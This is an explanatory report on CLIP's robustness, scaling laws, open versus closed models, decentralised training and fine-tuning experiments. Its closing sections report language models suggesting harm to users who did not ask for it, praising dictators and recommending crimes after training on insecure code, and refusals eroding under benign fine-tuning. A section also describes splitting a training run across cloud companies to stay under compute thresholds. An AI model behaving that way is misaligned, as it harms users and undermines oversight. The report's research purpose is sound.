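The open replication of CLIP reproduced the original's general robustness but not its particular strengths. The two models are almost equal on ImageNet, but the open model is 7 points better on sketches and 10 points worse on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older classifier got wrong.

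### Sketches in the training data

One possible explanation for CLIP's robustness is that its training data included the test images or close copies of them. ImageNet-Sketch is a distribution shift for a model trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include many sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

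To find out how much this mattered, they combined ImageNet with a 200-million-image version of LAION and removed the roughly 8.3 million images that were more similar to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet image was. They then retrained CLIP from scratch, and its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model with the same ImageNet accuracy trained only on ImageNet would score roughly 14%, so CLIP kept a lead of about 30 points.

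Close copies therefore explain only a small part of the advantage. But the experiment left many other sketches in the training set. A model could no longer learn from a drawing that closely resembled a test image of a dog, but it could still learn what drawings look like from drawings of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not try to remove every sketch, partly because it is unclear whether a tattoo, for example, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph counts as one.

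*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained classifiers to recognise an image's domain (its general style) and used them to separate natural images from renditions in LAION-400M. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled which combinations of domain and class CLIP saw during training. It found that CLIP needs to train on a variety of domains before it can handle a new one, or a familiar class in a domain where it has seen only other classes. Even then it can fail, and in some cases CLIP performed worse after training on other classes from a domain than after not seeing that domain at all.

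Nguyen and colleagues' results qualify the advice to collect diverse data. Models seem to need some variety of styles in their training data to handle unfamiliar ones, but combining more sources does not reliably make them more robust.

### Choosing a different reference

All these comparisons treat ImageNet as the ordinary test, though most CLIP models were not trained on it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. When ImageNet was the ordinary test, the YFCC models mostly looked more robust, scoring above the line for ImageNet models. When the ordinary test was drawn from YFCC instead, the ImageNet models looked more robust.

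The reversal occurs because a model does relatively badly on a reference test that does not match its training data. The formula then predicts a low score on shifted data as well, and a model that beats this low prediction looks robust.

The remedy was to use both reference tests at once. If *x* is a model's accuracy on one and *y* its accuracy on the other, the baseline becomes

logit(*b*(*x*, *y*)) = *w*₁ · logit(*x*) + *w*₂ · logit(*y*) + *c*,

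which is a plane instead of a line. For CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness over four shifted tests fell from 5.96 points to zero. For those trained on YFCC it fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The fit also improved greatly. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in scores among ImageNet, LAION and mixed models, while the two references together explained 98%.

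Adding a second variable can only improve such a fit, and the researchers had used the CLIP models themselves to fit the plane, so their test on models left out of the fitting is a better check. For LAION models from OpenCLIP, an open replication project, the average gain shrank from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

The challenge does not change the raw scores. At equal ImageNet accuracy, a CLIP model recognises far more sketches than a model trained on ImageNet, so it is the better choice for classifying sketches. But these scores do not show that CLIP has a general ability to withstand distribution shift. A model trained on web images learns from different material than one trained on ImageNet, and its ImageNet accuracy understates how much of that material it has learned.

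The second reference is a fair correction when the question is whether CLIP's training method does more with its data than other methods. That comparison should include accuracy on both kinds of data, and on it CLIP gains little or nothing. The correction is less suitable for choosing a model, because it removes the benefit of familiarity with web images, which may be why CLIP works for a particular user. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges the result but keeps ImageNet as its starting point because it studies shifts away from ImageNet.

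A narrower version of Fang and colleagues' main finding still holds. The training distribution largely determines which shifts a model handles well, but this is not evidence that web data makes models robust to shifts in general. In OpenAI's own tests, CLIP could read text in many images but recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard benchmark on which people reach 99.75%. OpenAI attributed the failure to poor generalisation to images that the pretraining data did not cover.

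### Language models

A similar pattern appears in text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) on one dataset relates to its loss on another. Plots of this relationship resemble the lines for image classifiers. The pretraining data determined the trend. Model size, the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces), the settings of the training algorithm and the architecture generally had limited effect, even when the architectures were as different as Llama and Mamba. The researchers advise developers to choose pretraining data for performance on later tasks and architecture for efficiency.

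The image results need further tests before they can be applied to today's assistants. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and one accepted label for each picture, whereas a language model may write a program or carry out a project with many acceptable outcomes. Developers also continue to train assistants after pretraining, so there is no single training distribution from which to draw a reference test. That later training could change robustness considerably. Crabbé and colleagues confirm that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it less robust. The experiments also cover only natural shifts, such as the shift to sketches, so they don't measure how well a model's refusals withstand someone trying to remove them.

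The experiments also used only as much data as a university group could afford. Effective robustness does not measure how quickly accuracy improves as data grows, so scaling experiments are needed for that. A large enough gain in ordinary accuracy can outweigh a poor slope, as in the invented example above.

### What the weights and the data each contributed

Because OpenAI published CLIP's weights, outsiders could do more than check its scores, which a hosted interface would also have allowed. Fang and colleagues reused the text half, and LAION's makers used the model as a filter. Crabbé and colleagues examined its internal activity and found that many robust CLIP models have a few "outlier features", numbers in the image's representation that are far larger than the rest. The non-robust models they studied have none. Checking for outlier features could help diagnose models whose training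 data is secret, but the test is incomplete because fine-tuned models lost these features while keeping some of their robustness, and it doesn't explain where the robustness came from.

To find out where robustness comes from, researchers had to change the training data and retrain. They used public datasets similar enough to OpenAI's to produce models that behaved much like CLIP. Their explanation of CLIP's own robustness is therefore an inference from similar models. It is well supported, but nobody outside OpenAI can test it directly by removing the sketches from CLIP's original training set and retraining.

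Outsiders can apply the two-reference method to the open replications of CLIP but not to OpenAI's own CLIP, because the method requires knowing each model's training data. A developer that will not publish its training set could partly fix this by releasing a small random sample of it to use as a reference test. Outsiders could then measure robustness more fairly, though they still could not rerun the training.

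## Scaling experiments and the openness they require

The training method that works best on a small budget may not work best on a large one. A group that can pay for only one large run therefore needs to predict which method will do best before it starts. It can estimate this with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts error from compute, data or model size. Unlike effective robustness, a scaling law describes how fast error falls as the budget grows, on ordinary or shifted data.

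### Fitting a curve to small runs

Researchers train a series of models on different budgets, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a computer performs. At each budget they keep the model with the lowest error *E*. They then fit

*E* = *b* · *C*ᵃ

where *C* is the compute and the constants *b* and *a* are the ones that best match the points. The exponent *a* is negative because error falls as compute grows. On logarithmic axes the points should lie on a straight line with slope *a*.

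In an invented example, models trained with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP have errors of 60%, 48% and 38.4%. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 0.8, so the scaling law predicts an error of 30.7% at 10²¹ FLOP. The three small runs together use about a ninth of the compute of the large one. If a second method's curve predicts 27% at 10²¹ FLOP, the group should probably choose that method, even if it did worse in the small runs.

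MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* recommends starting with about five models of different sizes and discarding measurements from very early in training, which are noisy. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues released more than 4,000 checkpoints of language models with varied shapes and learning rates, and found that these choices affect the recommendations drawn from fitted scaling laws.

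### One architecture, two slopes

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, fitted such curves to OpenCLIP models trained on LAION's public image-caption pairs. They varied model size, dataset size (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs) and training length. For comparison, they fitted the same formula to three sizes of CLIP that OpenAI had released. The table gives the exponents and, in brackets, the factor by which a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error.

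| Test | OpenCLIP, public data | OpenAI's CLIP, private data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.11 (0.78) | −0.16 (0.69) |
| ImageNet robustness sets | −0.13 (0.74) | −0.24 (0.58) |
| Image retrieval, MS-COCO | −0.08 (0.83) | −0.05 (0.89) |
| Image retrieval, Flickr30K | −0.19 (0.65) | −0.10 (0.79) |

A tenfold increase in compute would reduce OpenCLIP's error on shifted data from 40% to about 30% (10⁻⁰·¹³ ≈ 0.74), and that of OpenAI's CLIP from 40% to about 23% (10⁻⁰·²⁴ ≈ 0.58). The difference grows with the compute budget. To halve this error, OpenCLIP would need about 200 times the compute and OpenAI's CLIP about 18 times.

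*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), which used 255 openly released language models, separates the initial gap between two kinds of data from the rate at which scale changes it. The same idea applies to CLIP models if we divide the power law for error on shifted data by the one for error on ordinary data. Ten times the compute multiplies the ratio of shifted to ordinary error by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁸ ≈ 0.83 for OpenAI's CLIP but by 10⁻⁰·⁰² ≈ 0.95 for OpenCLIP, so scale alone barely changed OpenCLIP's ratio.

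The architectures were identical and the training recipes similar, so Cherti and colleagues suspect that the data caused the difference, which is consistent with the training experiments on robustness. The way OpenAI collected its 400 million pairs may have made them more similar to ImageNet. LAION's makers filtered their data with one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models, which may have made it better suited to retrieval, the task of finding the right image for a caption. Batch sizes also differed, but in control runs batch size had an effect of only 0.2–0.5%.

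The slope for OpenAI's CLIP is much less certain than the one for OpenCLIP because it is fitted to three models. The formula has two constants, which leaves only one degree of freedom for checking the fit. Nobody outside OpenAI can add more points, because the training data is private.

### Comparing two methods on open data

Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, used scaling laws to choose between two training methods, openCLIP and openMaMMUT, which learns to write captions as well as match them with images. For each method, they combined 15 model designs with 11 lengths of training, from 1.28 million to 3 billion examples, and tuned the batch size and learning rate for every run. They used two public datasets, DataComp-1.4B and Re-LAION-1.4B, and ran a smaller set of experiments on a third,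 DFN-1.4B.

Their formula has two more constants than the simple power law:

*E* = *A* · (*C* + *B*)⁻ᵅ + *F*

*B* lets the curve flatten at very small budgets, where a model does little better than guessing, and *F* is the error that remains no matter how much compute is used. To check the curves, the researchers fitted them only to runs below a certain budget and compared the predictions with the larger runs they had left out.

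openCLIP was better at small budgets and openMaMMUT at large ones. With the constants fitted on DataComp, the predicted ImageNet error at 10¹⁹ FLOP is about 42% for openCLIP and 45% for openMaMMUT. At 10²⁰ FLOP the two are level at just under 30%, and at 10²¹ openMaMMUT leads with about 20% against 22%. A group that tested both methods only at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have picked the wrong one for a large run. The crossing fell between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP on all three datasets, for both classification and retrieval, and openMaMMUT also did better at large budgets on the average of five ImageNet robustness sets.

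The fitted exponents are almost the same, 0.227 and 0.233, so most of openMaMMUT's predicted advantage at very large budgets comes from its lower floor *F*, 0.076 against 0.111. The floor is hard to estimate from runs that are still far above it. A larger run, which trained a big openMaMMUT model on 12.8 billion examples, reached 80.3% accuracy, below the curve's prediction of 82.0% (confidence interval 81.5% to 82.6%). Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repetition, since the model was trained on each of DataComp's 1.4 billion pairs about nine times and the curve assumes mostly fresh data. But an openCLIP model with the same repetition missed its prediction by only 0.4 points. openMaMMUT still scored higher than openCLIP, by just over 1 point instead of the predicted 2.4.

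The same procedure can check other people's claims. Google's SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different loss, had a reputation as the better image encoder, but its developers had trained it on private data. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained SigLIP on DataComp, it scaled no better than openCLIP. They therefore argue that the whole pipeline must be open, including dataset composition, training and evaluation. If two models differ in both method and data, and one dataset is secret, nobody can tell which difference produced the better score.

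Datasets can also be compared this way, if the tests are chosen carefully. Models trained on DFN did best on both ImageNet and MS-COCO. However, DFN was filtered with a model fine-tuned on data from both collections, so part of its lead may come from this overlap with the tests.

Even public data does not stay fully available. Re-LAION and DFN are lists of links to images on the web, and about 30% of the links were dead when the researchers tried to download the images. A group that downloads the images later will get a somewhat different dataset.

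Small runs also add up to a lot of computation. The study used 2.27 million hours of processor time, about 64 times as much as the large openMaMMUT run. A group choosing between two methods on one dataset would need far less, and it can reuse the published checkpoints. Researchers usually lower the learning rate on a schedule fitted to a run's planned length, so each length needs its own run, and this accounts for much of the processor time. With a constant learning rate, one run per model size provides data points for every length. Nezhurina and colleagues report a saving of 98% and found the crossing in the same place, although the hours they list for DataComp fell by less, from about 1.03 million to 372,000.

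### How much openness other research needs

Comparing training methods requires an especially high degree of access to a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines what access other kinds of research require and identifies three problems with closed models.

The provider may change the model between experiments. In a 2023 test that Michaelov and colleagues cite, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between the March and June versions. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions.

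A hosted product may combine a language model with other components, such as hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If the product does well at arithmetic, a researcher cannot tell whether the model or the calculator did the calculations.

Finally, an interface usually returns only text, while many tests need the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. Suppose a camper without a pillow wants to stuff a sweater to use as one. Leaves would be an unusual choice but would work, while water would not. Researchers can learn something about a model's knowledge of the physical world by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "leaves" and "water", even if it would write neither. Asking the model to choose between them in words is a different test, which favours models with more training in answering questions.

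Publishing the weights largely solves all three problems. A downloaded model stays fixed, runs without the surrounding product and gives access to every probability. Michaelov and colleagues therefore consider weights sufficient for evaluating and comparing finished models. A closed model is enough to show that some system can do a task, or to produce an answer that people can check, such as a mathematical proof. Studies of why a model behaves as it does may also need its training data, code and checkpoints. The stricter demand from Nezhurina and colleagues is consistent with this, because they were comparing ways of training, and finished weights do not show which part of the training made the difference.

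One objection is that only closed models have the most advanced abilities. Michaelov and colleagues reply that high performance is not generally a good reason to choose a closed model, because reported scores are not a sound basis for comparison without stable versions and a known system. This reply works for claims about which model is better, but it is less convincing for questions about very capable systems themselves, since findings about a weaker open model may not carry over to them.

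Another objection is that closed models are easy to use, while running a large open one takes hardware and expertise. Hosting companies and publicly funded services partly remove this barrier. One such service, the US National Deep Inference Fabric, gives researchers free access to the internal states of open models. Some research should use closed models anyway. A study of how chatbots affect people should examine the ones people use, and Michaelov and colleagues agree.

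Open weights do not guarantee sound conclusions either, because without the training data nobody can rule out that a model trained on the test questions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out, for example, that OpenAI has not published how it trained its gpt-oss models.

### Fully open language models

Few developers release language models with everything such studies need. Ai2 is one, and a Swiss team is another. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) published the Swiss model's weights and code under a permissive licence and used only public datasets. However, users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the model, and they have to get some of the data from its original providers.

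Small fully open models have caught up with open-weight ones. *Instella* (2025) reported that earlier fully open models with 3 billion parameters were well behind the best open-weight models on tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a successor to Instella that matches or beats both fully open and open-weight models of comparable size. The new model is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of its parameters (2.8 billion of 16 billion) to process each token, a word or piece of a word.

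The largest fully open effort is Marin, a project that began at Stanford University and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena. In August 2026 it started training a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. A common approximation puts training at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, which gives

6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

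Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, has about five times as many parameters in total.

Marin also uses scaling laws to make predictions that outsiders can check. Before the run began, the team published a forecast of the model's final loss, based on runs 300 times smaller, so it cannot adjust the forecast to fit the result. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that an earlier forecast, for a model 300 times larger than the ones it was based on, was accurate to within 0.2%, and that the loss of a later run with a new architecture was within 1% of its forecast. Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss, but forecasting scores on tests of knowledge, programming or mathematics takes a second fitted step, according to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*.

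A gift from the foundation of Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, pays for the compute. Open Athena says in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that the frontier is out of reach for most academic laboratories, non-profits and even most commercial laboratories. Such groups can use scaling laws to decide what to train, but they still need someone to pay for the large run.

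### Training over many sites

Pooling hardware in different places might let more groups afford a scaling experiment. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the computers and no central body is in charge.

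The main technical obstacle is communication. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in a data centre update one another several times a second. Home connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) over ordinary home connections would take about 5,000 years if the computers exchanged full updates after every step.

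The usual solution is to communicate less often and send less each time. Each of *R* contributors starts from the same weights *θ*, trains alone for many steps and arrives at its own weights *θ*ᵣ. It then shares only the difference, Δᵣ = *θ* − *θ*ᵣ, and everyone applies the average:

new *θ* = *θ* − *α* · (Δ₁ + … + Δ_R) / *R*

where *α* sets the size of the step. Exchanging updates once every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to about ten, so developers also compress the differences. In Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, contributors trained for 30 steps at a time and sent only the largest changes, at low precision. This shrank each message more than 146 times. Each contributor kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later messages.

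*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips could join without approval. The model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the Marin run's compute. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet, because the models also differed in data and recipe, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023.

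Open participation in training does not have to produce open weights. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that splits the model among the contributors, so that computers with little memory can take part and no party ever holds all the weights. An extension is meant to prevent anyone from extracting the full weights. A model of this kind would have many owners, but outside researchers could not download and study it.

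At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. The compute used in such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the trends will continue, because the networks would have to gather an enormous amount of hardware. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation.

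### Rules that count compute

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Splitting a training run across many sites does not reduce the total, so the law still applies, but the run becomes harder to detect. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer divides a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally among 40 cloud companies. Each company sees a job of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the threshold. The companies might recognise the pattern from traffic between sites, but only if they shared information. That traffic can also be infrequent, as in INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, whose contributors synchronised just once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues think this kind of evasion has become much more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

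Anyone can estimate the compute used by a public project such as Covenant-72B from the published model size and number of training tokens, but it is less clear whom a regulator should hold responsible or who could stop the run. For now, there is usually someone a regulator could turn to. In Covenant-72B, a validator scores contributions and decides which to include, and Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised system in 2025.

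A decentralised model would also cross a fixed compute threshold at a lower level of ability than a centralised one. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a training run over 10,000 separate computers would need about six times the compute of a centralised run to reach the same performance.

For companies with their own data centres, the change is probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* finds that training a model across a dozen distant sites is feasible, but expects developers to build larger single sites first. Regulators can question a known company wherever its chips are. Enforcement that depends on finding large data centres will work less well against volunteer networks, but only for models those networks can train. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful because training over many sites needs at least as much computing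 power as training at one, and the contributors to Covenant-72B needed some of the most advanced chips available.

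## Fine-tuning experiments on robustness and safe behaviour

Casper and colleagues describe the freedom to adapt open models as key to their benefits and a reason their risks are hard to manage. People with good intentions cause some of the harm. A hospital that fine-tunes an image model on its own scans may make it less accurate on scans from elsewhere, and a company that fine-tunes an assistant on its own documents may weaken the assistant's refusals. Owners can easily miss these losses because the model improves at the task they are measuring.

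### Feature distortion

Most layers of an image classifier turn a picture into features, a list of numbers that describes the picture. The last layer, the head, turns the features into a label. For a new task, a developer usually adds a head with random weights and then trains either the head alone or the whole model.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared these options on ten distribution shifts, starting from CLIP and other pretrained models. In one test, models trained on satellite images from North America had to classify images from Africa and Europe. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last row shows a remedy that combines the two options.

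| What the developer trains | Familiar data, average | Shifted data, average | Satellite images, North America | Satellite images, Africa and Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 85.1 | 59.3 | 56.5 | 32.0 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 36.6 |
| Head first, then whole model | 85.7 | 68.9 | 51.8 | 36.8 |

Training the whole model gave scores about 2 points higher on familiar data and about 7 points lower on shifted data than training only the head. Whole-model training did better under shift on only two of the ten tests, both of which closely resemble the familiar data.

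Kumar and colleagues call the cause feature distortion. A model with two inputs, one feature and one head weight is enough to show how it works. Its output is

*f*(*x*) = *v* · (*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂)

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ define the feature and *v* is the head. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that pretraining has already found the ideal feature, with *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, and that the right answer is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. The head then only needs to learn *v* = 2. In all the fine-tuning examples, however, *x*₂ happens to be 0.

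Training the head alone moves *v* to 2, and the model is then correct on every input. Training the whole model from *v* = 0 leads to a different result.

1. Because *v* is wrong, the model makes errors, and training reduces them by raising both *v* and *b*₁.
2. *b*₂ stays at 1. With *x*₂ always at 0, changing *b*₂ would not affect the errors.
3. Training ends when *v* · *b*₁ = 2. If each step is very small, this happens at *v* ≈ 1.25 and *b*₁ ≈ 1.60.

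The model now computes 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂. It is still perfect on data like the fine-tuning examples, but when *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1 it answers 1.25 instead of 2.

The remedy is to train the head first and then the whole model. In the example, *v* is already 2 when the second stage begins, so no errors remain to distort the feature. In the real experiments, the two-stage method had the best average on both kinds of data, although on the North American satellite images it lost most of the gain from full fine-tuning.

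Measurements inside one network agreed with the theory. Full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images about 13% further than those of shifted images, and the two-stage method moved both less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning did. Stopping full fine-tuning early did not solve the problem. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, it reached only 61.3% accuracy on shifted data, against 67.1% for training the head alone.

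The theory assumes good pretrained features and a large distribution shift. When Kumar and colleagues started from an older model with weaker features, full fine-tuning could also do better under shift, so it is less risky for a developer with a poor starting model.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

CLIP has a usable head from the start, because it can build one from written descriptions of the classes. Full fine-tuning still makes it less robust, so a good head reduces the problem without removing it. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, therefore added a step after fine-tuning. If *w*₀ is the original model's weights and *w*₁ the fine-tuned model's, the final model has the weights

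*w* = (1 − *a*) · *w*₀ + *a* · *w*₁

with *a* between 0 and 1. If a particular weight is 0.2 in the original and 0.6 after fine-tuning, for example, *a* = 0.5 sets it to 0.4. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted tests | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuned, head only | 85.2 | 72.6 | 76.1 |
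| Fine-tuned, whole model | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Average of original and whole-model versions, *a* = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

The averaged model did better than both of the models it was made from, on familiar and shifted data. On six further shifts, averaging raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points, and it lowered accuracy on familiar data by at most 0.3 points. The averaged model is a single model of the usual size, so it takes no more compute to run.

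This is surprising, because averaging two networks that started from different random weights normally gives a model no better than guessing. Here fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Wortsman and colleagues leave the exact reason open. When only the head is fine-tuned, the result is easier to explain, because averaging the weights is mathematically the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. The models make different mistakes. The original tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on familiar images, so the combined prediction usually follows the model that is stronger on that kind of image.

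Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Two fine-tuning runs were only 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under distribution shift, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet accuracy could not have known which run to keep. Trying another value of *a* requires no new training.

The formula requires both *w*₀ and *w*₁, but customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service usually receive neither. They could average the two models' outputs if the interface returned suitable scores, but they would have to pay for both models on every input. The provider could average the weights for them, but they would depend on it to offer that service.

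Later work found that the size of the benefit depends on the starting model. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned classifiers on one of eight variants of ImageNet, such as sketches or cartoons, and tested them on the other seven. For a model pretrained only on ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the other variants by 1.3 points, the two-stage method raised it by 2.3, and averaging the fine-tuned model with the original raised it by 3.6. CLIP models pretrained on LAION's two billion web images started with the highest accuracy on most of these variants but lost the most accuracy. After fine-tuning on small datasets, they were less accurate under distribution shift than models pretrained on far less data. Training only the head worked best for them. The strongest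 open model is therefore not always the best starting point for a small specialist dataset.

Wortsman and colleagues had tested only image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to text by averaging an early and a late checkpoint from the same fine-tuning run. It reports that the averaged model combined the varied answers of the early checkpoint with the accuracy of the late one. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts.

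### Merging specialists

A developer can also average several fine-tuned models with each other. *Model soups* (2022) found that this often gives a better model than picking the best of them. Since sites such as Hugging Face hold many fine-tuned versions of the same open models, people could in principle combine skills that others have already paid to train. The simplest method, task arithmetic, adds up what each version changed:

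*w* = *w*₀ + *λ* · [(*w*₁ − *w*₀) + (*w*₂ − *w*₀) + … ]

With one fine-tuned model and *λ* = *a*, this is the averaging formula again.

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024), an early large-scale study, tested merging up to eight specialist versions of Google's PaLM-2, a closed model, with up to 64 billion parameters. Larger models merged more easily, and merging eight large specialists often gave better results on unfamiliar tasks than training one model on all the specialists' tasks.

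Merging models that people have already published has brought much smaller gains. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four Llama and Qwen models and merged 12 public fine-tuned versions of each in various combinations. Of the six merging methods they tested, only task arithmetic reliably improved on the original model, generally by less than 1% on average over 16 benchmarks. The gains may be smaller than Yadav and colleagues' partly because these models had at most 8 billion parameters. Another likely reason is that Yadav and colleagues trained each specialist on a separate kind of task, while published versions have overlapping or conflicting aims.

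Average scores can also hide the loss of a whole skill. In *FusionEval*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) merged five specialist models built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model merged by task arithmetic kept an average of 91% of the relevant specialist's performance on each test. But on tool use, which means calling outside software correctly, it scored 31.1, compared with the specialist's 66.0. Specialists in other subjects scored almost 30, so hardly any of the skill had carried over. A new model trained under the specialists' supervision scored 66.1 on tool use, but this method required more data and computation.

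### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its learned refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports this effect with common datasets in both Llama-2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested 138 versions of eight open models, each fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning on collections of general instructions and answers usually weakened refusals, whereas fine-tuning on maths problems or medical exam questions rarely did. The share also varied by chance, by as much as 26 points between runs with the same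 model and data.

A model might refuse less because it can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still can but the difference affects its responses less often. Cao and colleagues tested these explanations with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They trained the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in every version, including those that answered most harmful requests. At the last position before the answer, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others.

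The models therefore still encoded whether a request was harmful. Some of the change at the last position is probably unrelated to safety, because a probe for request length also got worse there. But the harmfulness probe's performance tracked the loss of refusals much more closely than the length probe's did, and versions that had lost more refusals separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly there. This is still a correlation, and a probe can detect information that the model does not use.

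The result resembles the loss of accuracy under distribution shift. Harmless fine-tuning data contains no harmful requests, so failing to refuse them does not increase the training error, just as mistakes on inputs with *x*₂ = 1 did not increase it in the two-input example. Safety training taught the original model to refuse, but this behaviour did not carry over to the fine-tuned model.

One remedy is to protect the internal patterns behind refusals during fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tested this on two models, using a standard set of school maths problems. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced safety substantially, while the protected models kept much more of it and remained competitive at maths. Cao and colleagues found almost no loss of safety in one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, after training on the same problems. The training settings or the safety tests must account for the difference,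 so a developer can't rely on a dataset's reputation for being safe.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, and it can also make a model suggest harm to users who didn't ask for it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on code with security flaws that nobody had requested. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Such answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions and 6% of responses to 48 preregistered questions.

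This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour is known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o, a closed model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models did not show the same effect after training on secure code, or on flawed code that the data presented as teaching material, so flawed code alone did not explain it.

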